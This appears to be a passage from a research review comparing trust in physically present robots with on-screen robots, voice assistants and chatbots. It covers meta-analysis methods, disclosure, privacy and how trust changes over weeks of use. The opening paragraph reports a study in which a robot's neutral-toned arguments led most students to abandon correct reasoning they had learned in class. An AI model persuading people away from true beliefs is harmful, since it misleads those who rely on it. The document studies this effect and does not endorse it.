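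Most students gave up correct reasoning about material they knew from class, which is worrying for anyone who wants to put such robots in schools. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that the robot's neutral tone may have made its arguments seem more objective, and that robots should signal uncertainty when their information is less reliable. They also suspect that students who often use chatbots may resist less, but the study had only 22 participants, so later studies would need to test this.

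None of the students argued with the same program on a laptop or through a speaker. The researchers tried to make the robot rely on its arguments rather than on authority or charm, so a text chatbot might well have persuaded many of the same students.

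## Why reviews of the experiments disagree

Reviews of the experiments on robots' bodies have reached nearly opposite conclusions. Reviews from 2015 and 2019 concluded that robots do better when they are physically present, while two analyses from 2025 found no significant difference between a robot in the room and an image or simulation of one. They disagree partly because the earlier reviews counted the experiments that favoured the physically present robot, while the 2025 analyses averaged the sizes of the effects. The reviews also covered different experiments and outcomes, and a difference can be quite large without being statistically significant.

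### Counting the experiments that favour the robot

Li reviewed 33 experiments and recorded the direction of their results. People found robots more persuasive and viewed them more positively when the robots were in the same room than when they saw the same robots on video or virtual characters on a screen. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. But they responded in much the same way to a physical robot shown on a screen and a virtual agent. Li therefore attributed the robots' advantage to physical presence, not physical embodiment. The conclusion about embodiment is weaker than the one about presence, because it depends on experiments failing to find a difference.

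Deng and colleagues sorted their 65 studies into five categories. They classed 63.1 per cent as solely positive for the physical robot, 15.4 per cent as mixed but positive on balance, and 15.4 per cent as neutral. The remaining 6.1 per cent were negative, or mixed but negative on balance. They also counted results for what people thought of the agent separately from results for how well people did the task.

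| Outcome | Favoured the physical robot | Neutral | Favoured the alternative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of the agent | 43 | 7 | 7 | 57 |
| Task performance | 37 | 12 | 3 | 52 |

The review lists 57 studies of task performance, but the counts add up to 52. It reports that 71.15 per cent favoured the robot, which is 37 out of 52, so the 57 is probably a slip. Even with 57 studies, the share would be 65 per cent.

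These counts show that positive results are common, but they give small effects the same weight as large ones. Deng and colleagues also explained away neutral results more readily than positive ones. They suggested that neutral results might come from noisy data or other features of an experiment's design, though noise can produce positive results too. They acknowledged that many studies were small and might lack the statistical power to detect real effects.

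Putting a study in a single category can also hide disagreement between its measures. Deng and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Segura and others in which people found a robot less annoying than its virtual version and chose to interact with it more, but didn't rate it correspondingly higher. Whether this result favors the robot depends on whether the reviewer gives more weight to people's choices or their ratings.

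### The same studies, two verdicts

Suppose five experiments test whether people trust a robot museum guide more in the room than on a screen. Three are small and two are large, with these invented results:

| Experiments | People in each group | Effect in each, d | 95 per cent interval | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small | 20 | 0.70 | 0.06 to 1.34 | Favours the robot |
| Two large | 200 | −0.05 | −0.25 to 0.15 | Neutral |

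A reviewer who counts significant results would report that 60 per cent of the experiments favoured the robot in the room and none favoured the screen. But the small experiments had 120 participants in total, and the large ones had 800. Weighting each effect by its number of participants gives the robot an average advantage of only (120 × 0.70 − 800 × 0.05) ÷ 920, or about 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.08 to 0.18.

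Many meta-analyses instead use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and gives small studies more weight. Here it would raise the average to about 0.26, with an interval from about −0.05 to 0.56. That is still not significant, but the interval includes advantages large enough to be useful.

Counting significant results can also miss an effect. If four experiments with 25 people in each group all found a d of 0.4, none of the results would be significant. Yet the pooled confidence interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.68, which is good evidence of an effect.

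*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* (2026) shows how comparing results only by whether they are statistically significant can mislead. Physical robots improved children's social and emotional skills by an average of 0.33 standard deviations, which was significant, while virtual robots improved them by 0.23, which wasn't. The difference between the two averages was far from significant (p = 0.636), so these results don't establish that only physical robots help. The virtual average was much less certain because it came from only eight results, compared with 158 for physical robots.

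Reviews that rely on authors' own conclusions can also misclassify results. In *Social robots*, a meta-analysis of learning with robots, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) describe a Japanese study that reported its robot to be as effective as a human teacher. They calculated that the robot group scored 0.85 standard deviations lower. A review that relied on the study's stated conclusion would count this result as neutral.

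### Averages that still disagree

The robot's advantage sometimes remains when studies are pooled. *A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (Liang and Nejat, 2022) combined 14 studies that compared a robot in the room with a physical robot shown on a screen. Averaged over all outcomes, the robot in the room did better by 0.76 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.37 to 1.15). That is close to a large effect, and it supports Li's view that sharing a room matters.

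Esterwood and colleagues compared physically present robots with the same type of robot shown on a screen or in virtual reality. They examined how human-like the robots seemed to people, how much social presence people felt and how engaged they were. These outcomes are not measures of trust, but the researchers chose them partly because earlier work links them to trust and acceptance.

They reported correlations, which the table also shows as approximate d values. I² is the estimated percentage of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain.

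| Outcome | Studies | Average r | 95 per cent interval, r | Same interval as d | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 11 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | −0.37 to 0.30 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | −0.90 to 0.08 | 75% |
| Social presence, screens only | 7 | −0.25 | −0.57 to 0.04 | −1.39 to 0.08 | 77% |

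All the intervals include zero, so none of the differences is significant. Esterwood and colleagues don't state whether a negative number favours the physical robot or its substitute. They label the table rows by type of substitute, which suggests that a negative number means the substitute scored lower. This is an inference, but it also fits the earlier reviews.

If this reading of the signs is correct, the data on screens are compatible with anything from a very large advantage in social presence for the robot in the room to a negligible advantage for the screen. If the signs run the other way, the screen could have the very large advantage instead. The average of −0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.5, a medium effect. The evidence on human-likeness is more informative, because its interval excludes an average difference of half a standard deviation in either direction.

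If sharing a space with a robot produces social presence, a robot seen in virtual reality should come closer to a physical robot than one on a flat screen does, because a headset can make the robot seem to share the person's space. The average difference in social presence from a physical robot was almost exactly zero for virtual reality, compared with −0.25 for screens. But only four studies used virtual reality, and their interval ran from −0.45 to 0.45, so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

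The second 2025 analysis, a preprint called *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, provides stronger evidence against a general effect. It covers 30 studies of acceptance with 1,944 participants. The average correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16, or roughly −0.04 to 0.32 as a d. This rules out a medium or large average difference, whether positive numbers favour the physical or the virtual version.

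The preprint divides acceptance into eight parts, including trust, attitude, intention to use and actual use. Trust showed no significant difference, and the averages for the eight parts ranged only from −0.13 to 0.16. Results still varied a good deal between studies, and the type of display, the field of application, the person's role and the kind of measure did not explain why.

The pooled results conflict less than the reviews' conclusions do. Liang and Nejat's average for people's perceptions and attitudes was 0.65, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.20. If positive numbers in the acceptance preprint favour the physical robot, an average advantage of 0.2 would fit both analyses. De Winter and colleagues also found an average advantage of 0.20 for robots over virtual interfaces, but they measured learning, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Still, a small average benefit is more plausible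 than a large one or none.

### Which experiments and outcomes count

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what the reviewers included in their averages. Liang and Nejat found their clearest advantage, 0.80, for a category they called efficacy, which covers task performance, workload, compliance, and how competent and socially present the robot seemed. In one of the studies, 31 children with hearing impairments recognised sign language more accurately from a robot in the room than from the same robot on a screen. That is a real benefit of physical presence, but it may arise simply because hand shapes are easier to read in three dimensions. It is little evidence about trust, and it wouldn't count towards any of Esterwood and colleagues' three outcomes.

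In the same meta-analysis, the studies that measured something closer to trust had mixed results. In one study of 60 people, a Nao robot commented on participants' answers to puzzles about shapes. Participants followed its comments more readily and rated it as more credible in person than on a screen. But 18 high-school students who asked a Pepper robot questions showed no significant difference in trust between the physical and on-screen versions. The largest study involved 7,685 people in a shopping mall and a humanoid robot called RoboThespian. People interacted more readily with the physical robot than with its image on an LED screen, but they didn't comply with it more readily.

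Reviewers also disagree about whether to include outliers, the studies whose results lie far from the rest. Esterwood and colleagues removed them, including three of the 12 studies available for social presence. One was the 2008 paper by Kiesler and others that appears to describe the health interview with the robot Pearl. They also removed Powers and colleagues' 2007 paper on that interview from their analysis of human-likeness. Liang and Nejat kept the 2008 paper. Esterwood and colleagues report that restoring the outliers didn't significantly change their results, so this choice can't explain the whole conflict. Still, if a robot's body matters only in some situations, an outlier may come from one of those situations rather than from an error.

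The favourable average is probably too high because it leaves out unpublished results. If researchers tend to publish small studies only when they find large effects, the published small studies will show larger effects than the large studies do. Liang and Nejat found this pattern (p = 0.002), so they lowered their rating of the evidence. Esterwood and colleagues found no clear sign of it, but they had only 9 to 11 studies for each outcome, and tests on so few studies often miss it.

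De Winter and colleagues looked for favourable reporting more directly by having the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how positively 146 papers described their robots. Papers with more positive wording also reported larger effects (r = 0.47). Some correlation is natural, since a robot that works well deserves a better description. More surprisingly, robots' average advantage over the comparison group was 0.53 in studies from outside Europe and 0.17 in European ones. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for what each study had compared the robot with, so the regions a review draws its studies from could affect its conclusion.

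The size of a robot's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. In the same meta-analysis, robots had an advantage of 0.75 over no training, but only 0.20 over a virtual interface. Only the comparison with a virtual interface is evidence about the value of a robot's body, because the 0.75 mostly reflects the effect of teaching.

Even a trustworthy average would be a poor predictor of how a new robot will compare. In Liang and Nejat's analysis, I² was 97.4 per cent, so almost none of the variation between studies looked like chance. A rough calculation from their published interval suggests that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.7 to 2.3, so a physically present robot might do far better than one on a screen, or noticeably worse. Liang and Nejat tested whether the type of robot, the participants' age, the activity or the way people interacted with the robot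 explained the variation, and found no significant effect of any of them.

### Human-like features in physical and depicted robots

Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch's 2021 meta-analysis examined the effect of making robots more human-like. Their follow-up, *Embodiment Matters in Social HRI Research* (2023), examined whether that effect depends on people meeting a physical robot or seeing a depiction of one. Human-like features changed people's behaviour when the robot was physical, but not when it was only depicted. Questionnaire answers showed no such dependence.

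Esterwood and colleagues present their own result for engagement as contradicting this finding, because they saw no difference between physical and non-physical robots even in observed behaviour. But the two analyses address different questions, and both could be right. Suppose people follow a robot's suggestion at these rates:

| Setting | Plain robot | Human-like robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
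| In the room | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| On a screen | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In this invented case, a human-like design increases compliance by ten percentage points when the agent is in the room and has no effect when it is on a screen. Average compliance is still the same in both settings. A reviewer who analyzed the effect of human-likeness would therefore conclude that embodiment matters, while one who compared average compliance in the two settings would find no difference.

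The 2023 result suggests that testing a robot's face with pictures may mislead designers, because a human-like feature that has no effect on a screen may still change what people do when they meet the robot. The result doesn't show that people trust or comply with a physical robot more than a depicted one.

### One gallery tour in three settings

Few experiments have compared a real room, virtual reality and a screen using the same robot and task. *Virtual reality check* (Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme, 2023) did so with Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no arms. Temi guided 30 people around a small gallery of five paintings, and at each painting they could hear more about it or move on. Ten people toured a real gallery, ten wore a headset and ten used a gamepad to move through a simulation on a 30-inch screen.

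On average, people expected the robot to be trustworthy 84 per cent of the time in the real gallery, 82 per cent on the screen and 79 per cent in virtual reality. These differences weren't significant, but the researchers estimated that the study's statistical power for trust was only 15.5 per cent. The gap between the real gallery and the screen was about 0.2 standard deviations, and with ten people in each group, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 1.1.

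People in the real gallery rated their engagement (interest and enjoyment) at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.56 for those using the screen. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations but wasn't statistically significant. A vote count would record it as neutral and lose its size, while a meta-analysis would include it in its average as a medium-sized but very uncertain advantage for the real robot.

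Plomin and colleagues also measured how close people stayed to the robot, which some researchers treat as a behavioural sign of trust. On the way to the first painting, people stayed an average of 0.74 metres from it in the real gallery, 0.98 in virtual reality and 1.98 on the screen. By the fifth painting, the gap between the real gallery and the screen had shrunk to 0.12 metres and was no longer significant.

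If the researchers had measured distance only at the start, they might have reported that people trust a physical robot much more. A simpler explanation for the early difference is that people had to get used to the screen. Six of the ten participants had never used a gamepad, and two said they stood back to fit both the painting and the robot into view.

### An image of a robot is not a chatbot

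Robots are expensive and hard to modify, so many experiments use videos or simulations instead. The 2025 analyses address whether people respond to these as they would to the real machine, which is a different question from whether an AI agent should have a body at all.

A simulated robot keeps the real one's face and gestures, and people can still think of it as a robot. A chatbot or smart speaker usually has no face or gestures, and people don't usually think of it as a robot. De Winter and colleagues compare physical robots with virtual interfaces, but they group virtual robots with tablets and laptops, so their result doesn't show how physical robots compare with each.

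Based on the 2025 analyses, a hospital that replaces its lobby robot with a life-size animation of the same robot could reasonably expect little change in how willing visitors are, on average, to use it. Neither analysis estimates the effect of replacing the robot with a speaker, which would remove its face, gaze and gestures as well as its body.

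## Robots compared with voice assistants and chatbots

Only a few experiments have compared a robot with a speaker or a chatbot, and most of them are recent. People sometimes feel that a robot understands them better, but there is little evidence that they trust it more, and for many tasks they find text more useful.

### Feeling understood

Markelius, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *Social Robotics for Disabled Students*, asked 31 disabled students at Cambridge to do two support tasks. In one, they asked how to get lecture recordings. In the other, they talked through a personal challenge while the agent asked questions to help them find their own solution. Each student did both tasks with the humanoid robot Pepper and with an Amazon Echo Dot speaker. The two devices ran the same program, which mixed scripted lines with GPT-4 replies. Students also did the tasks on a laptop without an AI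 agent, using a web browser to find the information and a form to describe the challenge.

The table shows how far the robot's ratings exceeded the speaker's on a five-point scale, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Personal challenge | Lecture recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of disability | 1.16 (0.42 to 1.90) | 0.98 (0.18 to 1.79) |
| Privacy | 0.80 (−0.13 to 1.72) | about 0.49 |
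| Clear, useful information | (not asked) | 0.93 (−0.16 to 2.01) |
| Ease of the task | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.28) | −0.33 (−1.43 to 0.76) |

The robot's lead of about one point for understanding is large, but it probably overstates the difference many of these students felt. The statistical model appears to estimate the lead for someone with none of the seven kinds of disability it included, and every participant had at least one. The model implies a lead of 0.31 in the personal task and zero in the information task for an autistic student with no other disability. It implies that the speaker did better for students with mobility difficulties, but only two participants had them. Markelius and colleagues write that the robot's lead was more pronounced for conditions such as specific learning differences.

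Pepper also spoke in its built-in voice, while the speaker used the default synthetic voice of the computer that ran the program. One student found the speaker jarring and monotonous and said the robot talked much better. Some of Pepper's lead may therefore come from its voice.

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, avoided this problem by hiding Pepper behind a black screen in their voice-only condition, so people heard the same voice whether or not they could see the robot. In a third condition, people typed to a chatbot. All three versions used the same GPT-3.5 model, and each of the 32 participants tried all of them. The researchers found no significant differences in how human-like, likeable or intelligent the agents seemed. They didn't ask people whether they felt understood, and the ratings varied too much to rule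 out a benefit from seeing the robot. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that Pepper's body explains its whole lead over the Echo Dot.

Since the robot and the speaker ran the same program, the robot can't have understood disability any better. It did give a stronger impression of listening, because it nodded while students talked and gestured when it greeted them. One student found the speaker more draining than the robot "even though they gave us the same information". Feeling listened to could help someone who finds it hard to ask for help. But students also rated the robot more disturbing than the speaker, on a scale that included the words "weird" and "creepy".

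### Trust

Markelius and colleagues didn't report trust separately. Their sociability scale combined "trustworthy" with "warm", "likeable" and "friendly". The robot scored much higher than the speaker on that scale, but this may be mainly because it seemed friendlier.

The most precise test of trust is the video experiment by Haresamudram and colleagues, in which a robot or a speaker booked a trip. They based their main conclusions on about 590 people, after leaving out one voice that many viewers found unclear or unpleasant. A rough calculation from the test results suggests that the body changed average trust by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, whether the questions treated the agent as a person or as a tool. That rules out a medium or large effect in this setting.

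The videos gave the robot little chance to benefit from its body, though. The robot used lights in its eyes and mouth to show when it was listening or speaking, much as the speaker used a glowing logo. Both agents also completed the booking, and in five of the six main groups the median trust score was 6 out of 7, so neither agent could have scored much higher.

Viewers even rated the speaker as slightly more human-like than the robot. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a 2023 study of banking chatbots by Kim and Im that may help explain this. People in that study found a highly intelligent agent more human-like when it had no body than when it had a badly designed one. Someone who hears only a voice can imagine a person behind it, and seeing a robot with glowing eyes may make that harder.

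People have also shown no clear difference in trust after talking to the agents themselves. In *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people an article about Katie Banks, a fictional young woman in financial difficulty. Each participant then talked to either the robot Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop, both running GPT-4o. The agent asked for help with a fundraiser for Katie. Half of the participants with each agent talked to a version instructed to sound empathetic, and the other half talked to a neutral version.

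The four groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the agent or how much social presence they felt. People offered to volunteer for an average of 3.7 hours after talking to the robot and 3.8 after talking to the chatbot. With 30 people for each agent, the true difference could be almost an hour and a half in either direction. It could be even larger, because the statistics in the paper fit a sample of 30 people rather than 60. The instructions about tone seem to have failed, since participants rated the neutral agents as slightly more empathetic than the empathetic ones. Volunteer hours are also weak evidence about trust, because someone who stuffs envelopes for Katie doesn't depend on the robot for anything.

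In the crossword pilot by Abu-raddaha and colleagues, the six participants were neutral on average about whether they trusted the robot or the voice-only ChatGPT more to give correct or useful answers, which was sensible, since both used GPT-4o. The same paper describes a 2024 experiment by Biswas and Murray in which people preferred to play rock-paper-scissors with the robot Pepper rather than with a disembodied AI, and were less suspicious that Pepper was cheating. Perhaps people find it easier to believe that an opponent is playing fairly when they can see it. That advantage might not extend to an agent that gives advice, because people can't tell whether advice is correct by watching the adviser.

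### Giving an assistant a face or a figure

Two further studies suggest that a visible body can even reduce trust, although neither compared a physical robot with a disembodied assistant.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, asked ten people with psychological training to play a distressed first-year student. They talked to an AI that offered support either as a voice alone or as a virtual human on a screen. Their average trust rating was 7.5 out of 10 for the voice and 7.05 for the virtual human. They also thought the voice addressed their concerns better, rating it 8.15 against 7.2. With only ten participants and no significance test, the differences could easily be due to chance. The voice-only version also ran on a different company's software, which may have affected how natural the conversation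 felt.

The participants' comments help explain why a face might not increase trust. Some liked having a friendly face to talk to, but others found it distracting, and one found its negative expressions distressing. Several felt less pressure with the voice alone, and one liked being able to imagine a trusted person behind it.

A small physical figure had a similar drawback in a driving simulator. In *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022), 116 people drove for about ten minutes while asking an assistant to find music, change the route and send a message. The assistant was either a head or a whole figure with arms and legs, and it appeared either on the car's screen or as an object on the dashboard. Its voice and facial expressions were the same in every version.

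Overall, drivers' trust did not differ significantly between the physical and on-screen versions. But when the assistant was a whole figure, they rated the system's credibility and accuracy lower with the object on the dashboard (5.90 out of 7) than with the picture on the screen (6.38). They also felt less in control with the physical figure (5.50 against 6.13). Cheng and colleagues suggest that the figure seemed like another person who wanted to take over the driving. That is plausible, but drivers rated trust and control in the same questionnaire, so the data can't show that one caused the other. The agent's form had no significant effect on how well people kept to their lane. No one drove with a voice alone, so it is unclear whether drivers would have trusted a plain voice assistant more than either figure.

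### What people are willing to say

People may trust an agent's answers but still not want to share personal information with it. In the health interview study by Powers and colleagues, people said less about their own bad behaviour to a physical robot than to a virtual agent. This raises the question of whether they would also be franker with a smart speaker or a chatbot than with a robot.

Laban, George and colleagues published three experiments in 2021 in which 26, 27 and 61 people answered personal questions from a human, a small Nao robot and a Google Nest Mini speaker. A hidden operator controlled both machines, which followed a script. Chiang, Laban and colleagues reanalysed the answers in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) and report that people tend to share less with machines than with humans in a single session. In the 2021 experiments, people also spoke at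 a higher pitch to the childlike Nao and more clearly to the Nest Mini.

For the reanalysis, software sorted the answers into themes by their meaning. No theme was significantly more common with one listener than with another, but the themes closely matched the questions. In the first experiment, for example, the agents asked about academic assessment, student finances and balancing university with the rest of life, and the software found themes of lecturers' feedback, financial independence and university life. People will mostly talk about the subject they were asked about, whichever agent asks. Chiang and colleagues accept that the questions may have limited the topics. The result therefore can't show whether people held back their more embarrassing answers from the robot or the speaker.

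The researchers also used three kinds of software to score how similar in meaning the answers to different listeners were, with 1 being a perfect match. Two gave scores of about 0.8 or higher, and the third gave scores from 0.27 to 0.49. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two people's answers to the same listener are, a comparison the reanalysis didn't include.

Repeated use may reveal more than a single session. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) analysed two weeks of transcripts from 26 students who did daily exercises where they lived, with either a robot or a chatbot. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. The students with the robot became more engaged and more intimate in what they expressed, while those with the chatbot became less so.

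The transcripts probably come from the experiment in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2024), because it had 14 students with a robot and 12 with a chatbot. The chatbot group began with much lower anxiety, averaging 46.8 compared with 66.4 for the robot group. Calmer students may have run out of worries to discuss sooner. The robot also spoke its replies, while the chatbot only displayed them, so a voice alone might have had some of the same effect.

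A robot makes some people more open and others more self-conscious. One of the Cambridge students opened up more because the robot felt "more present or human", while another felt able to say anything because it wasn't a real person. When Kim and colleagues asked people to invent a story with each agent, four participants felt uncomfortable with Pepper watching them. One was most at ease with the text chatbot because there was "no accountability". These people were only making up a story, but their reaction resembles the fear of judgement that Powers and colleagues suspected in their health interview.

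### Privacy

Markelius and colleagues conclude that embodiment significantly shaped how private the interaction felt, but the evidence for a difference between the robot and the speaker is weak. In the information task, students rated the speaker 0.90 points less private than the laptop, which was only just significant (p = 0.047). They rated the robot 0.41 points less private than the laptop, which wasn't significant. The robot therefore scored about 0.49 points above the speaker, but the paper doesn't report a test of that difference. In the personal task, the robot scored 0.80 points above the speaker, which wasn't significant.

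If students did find the speaker less private, its reputation could be the reason. The researchers point out that people are familiar with commercial voice assistants and have heard about their privacy risks. A student who distrusts an Amazon speaker because of those risks might feel as uneasy about an Amazon robot, and might not mind an unfamiliar speaker.

Students had no good reason to think their words were safer with the robot, because both devices used Google's service to transcribe speech and sent text to GPT-4 over the internet. A robot can also collect information that a simple speaker can't. Pepper, for example, used face recognition in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. People who want privacy from those around them may be better off typing. Kian and colleagues had all their students type their answers, partly so that nobody nearby could overhear them.

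### Usefulness

Kim and colleagues tested which tasks suit a robot by giving each participant one of four. People were more satisfied with the text chatbot than with the hidden voice, and marginally more satisfied with it than with the visible robot. The researchers attribute this to errors in spoken conversation. People's interview answers, however, depended on the task.

| Task | Agent that people tended to favour | Main reasons |
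|---|---|---|
| Following instructions to make a drink | Robot | They could ask questions while their hands were busy, and its attention encouraged them |
| Haggling over a second-hand item | Robot | Its face and movements helped to build rapport, though typing was more convenient |
| Choosing what to pack for a trip | Text chatbot | It answered quickly and left a written record |
| Inventing a story together | Text chatbot | They had time to think, and it didn't interrupt |

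Some of the robot's advantages in the drinks task came from speech, which a smart speaker could also provide. But participants found the hidden voice harder to use than the visible robot because they couldn't tell when it was their turn to talk. Pepper tilted its head and lowered its arms, which gave them a clue. Its body made the conversation easier to follow, as supporters of physical presence would expect.

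Any conversation may be a burden when the request is simple. When the Cambridge students looked for information about lecture recordings, using the laptop took less social energy than talking to either the robot or the speaker. They didn't rate the robot's information as significantly clearer than what they found on their own. After all the tasks, they rated a robot as less useful to them than they had expected, and they were more apprehensive than before about using robots to support disabled students. The six people in the crossword pilot also preferred the disembodied assistant, rating the voice-only ChatGPT at 4.33 out of 5 for helpfulness and the robot at 2.83. They thought the conversation with ChatGPT flowed better.

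Kian and colleagues used therapy exercises to test whether a robot could produce a benefit that lasted beyond a conversation. They gave each of 38 students a robot, a chatbot or ordinary worksheets for 15 days. The small robot had a crocheted cover and cost about 450 dollars to build. It raised and lowered its head as if breathing, and read out replies from the same GPT-3.5 model that the chatbot used.

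Over the 15 days, psychological distress fell most with the worksheets, which cost almost nothing and involved no agent. The average fall was 17.8 points with the worksheets and 8.8 with the robot, and both changes were significant. With the chatbot it was about 1.7 points, which wasn't significant. This doesn't establish that the robot worked better than the chatbot. A rough calculation puts the robot's advantage at about 7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from around −8 to 22. The chatbot group also started with less distress, so it had less room to improve.

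The robot seemed to work better within single sessions. Anxiety fell significantly after the exercise on five of the eight compulsory days with the robot, two with the chatbot and none with the worksheets. But counting significant days has the same weakness as counting significant studies. A cheap robot might be worth buying if it reliably calmed people after each session, but a larger trial would have to show that it calmed them better than a chatbot with a voice.

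### What stronger assistants could change

All the assistants in these live comparisons were much weaker than today's. The machines in the 2021 disclosure experiments could only follow their script. Kim et al. and Kian et al. used versions of GPT-3.5, and the later experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Spoken conversations were also often slow and awkward. For instance, the agents in Darwesh et al. waited for four seconds of silence before treating a person's turn as finished.

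Better speech software could remove one of the robot's advantages. If a voice assistant handles pauses and interruptions well, people no longer need to see a robot's head and arms to know when to talk. But robots can use the same software. Abu-raddaha and colleagues plan to give their robot a newer model and smoother real-time speech, which could well raise its poor score for helpfulness.

A stronger language model could also make a robot's body seem worse. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study found Pepper "kind of creepy" because it talked so well while its movements seemed random. The researchers concluded that fluent speech leads people to expect equally sophisticated gestures. If they are right, improving only a robot's conversation may widen the gap between what people expect and what they see.

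Haresamudram and colleagues' result is less likely to be out of date, because their agents followed a script and made no mistakes. It suggests that when an assistant does its job well, a body that adds little useful behaviour will make little difference to trust.

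## Whether the effect lasts and survives mistakes

Assistants in everyday use have to keep people's trust for months, and they make mistakes. Most experiments provide little evidence about either problem, because they last less than an hour and the agent rarely makes a mistake.

### The novelty problem

Most participants are used to computers but not robots, so a short experiment compares a familiar experience with a new one. *A Robotic Weight Loss Coach*, an early proposal for a longer study, noted that most earlier experiments were short and took place in laboratories. Researchers still don't agree on what counts as long-term. According to *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a six-week study of a conversational robot, suggested minimums include five sessions, or three on consecutive days.

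Novelty can raise or lower trust in a robot, since a new machine may excite people or make them uneasy. To find out how much of a robot's advantage comes from novelty, researchers need to give one group a robot and another group an alternative, such as a screen, then check whether the gap in trust changes over time. Following only the robot group isn't enough, because people might have warmed to a screen or tired of it just as quickly.

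### Weeks with a robot

In *The influence of a robot's embodiment on trust* (van Maris, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), people worked on a collaborative task with either a physical robot or a virtual agent, in ten sessions over six weeks. Their trust rose significantly over time, but it didn't differ significantly between the two agents. A thesis on the same experiment, *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust* (2017), reports that the change over time didn't differ significantly either. If novelty had greatly inflated trust in the robot, people should have trusted it clearly more than the virtual agent at first, and the gap should then have closed.

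At first, people's behaviour suggested that they were significantly less comfortable with the robot than with the virtual agent, but by the end they were more comfortable with the robot. A study with one session would have found only the robot's early disadvantage.

In *Robots at Home*, Kidd and Breazeal (2008) tested whether a robot could keep people interested in a tedious task. They recruited 45 people who were trying to lose weight and asked them to record their food and exercise every day for four weeks, with the option of two more. A third received Autom, a talking countertop robot that looked at the person and had a touchscreen. Another third received a computer with the same software and touchscreen, and the rest used a paper log. The software varied its small talk so that any two conversations were very unlikely to be the same.

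| Result | Robot | Computer | Paper log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average days of use | 50.6 | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Body weight lost | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The robot's average exceeds six weeks because people kept using it after the study period ended. A rough calculation puts its true lead over the computer between 4 and 25 days. However, the analysis covers only 33 of the 45 participants. This matters in a study of persistence because the other 12 may include people who gave up early.

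People also felt a closer alliance with the robot. Kidd and Breazeal measured this with a psychotherapy questionnaire that covers trust and belief in a shared goal. On a scale from 0 (strong agreement) to 600 (strong disagreement), answers averaged 68 for the robot and 234 for the computer. The groups lost about the same amount of weight. The researchers had predicted this because they thought any benefit from longer use would take much more time to appear.

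These results make it unlikely that a robot's appeal always disappears within a few days. But the computer had no voice or eyes and showed its half of the conversation only as text. A talking tablet might have kept people dieting for just as long, so the experiment can't separate the effects of Autom's body and voice.

Stroke patients also spoke favourably of a robot after several weeks. Koren, Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek (2022), in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, interviewed 16 people who had practised arm exercises in up to 15 sessions over five to seven weeks. Nine had received instructions and feedback from the robot Pepper and seven from a computer. Seven of the nine with Pepper expressed confidence that the system could do its job, compared with two of the seven with the computer. With so few patients, chance could easily produce a gap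 of that size (exact test, p ≈ 0.13).

Social presence doesn't seem to explain the robot's lead. Only four of the nine patients in the Pepper group spoke favourably of their system's social skills, compared with four of the seven in the computer group. One patient in the Pepper group said that machines can't create emotional relations, but he still thought the system was helping his hand.

Familiarity can also make people like robots less. In *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, 14 people aged 66 to 88, all living alone and new to robots, spent 48 hours with one at home. It encouraged them to reflect on their lives but didn't process what they said in reply. Most used it several times, for three or four minutes each time. Afterwards they were less anxious about robots, but they trusted advice from robots less, felt more discomfort and were less inclined to use a robot for long periods.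 This may be because the robot couldn't understand them. A speaker with the same limitation might have disappointed them as much, but the study had no comparison group.

*The persistence of first impressions* reports an experiment in which 49 people played a geography game with a robot three times, with three to ten days between sessions. Their impressions of its competence settled fastest, and their sense of threat fluctuated most. People continued to judge more and less human-like robots differently across the sessions, so a robot's appearance still mattered after repeated contact.

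### Do robots gain trust while software loses it?

In a 2020 review of research on trust in AI, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley proposed that how trust changes over time depends on the AI's form. Trust in robots tends to start low and rise, while trust tends to start high and fall for virtual AI, such as chatbots and animated characters, and for AI embedded in another product, such as a map application. One plausible explanation is that people are wary of an unfamiliar machine until it proves harmless, but expect more from fluent software than it delivers.

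If the proposal is right, robots will usually look worse in a single session than after a month. The longer studies only partly support the proposal.

| Evidence | Agent | Period | Change | Fits the proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Maris and colleagues | Robot or virtual agent | 6 weeks | Trust rose, with no significant difference between agents | For the robot only |
| *Say what you want, I’m not listening!* | Robot | 48 hours | Trust in robots' advice fell | No |
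| Replika users, cited in *The impact of encouraging utterances* | Chatbot | 12 weeks | Trust rose | No |
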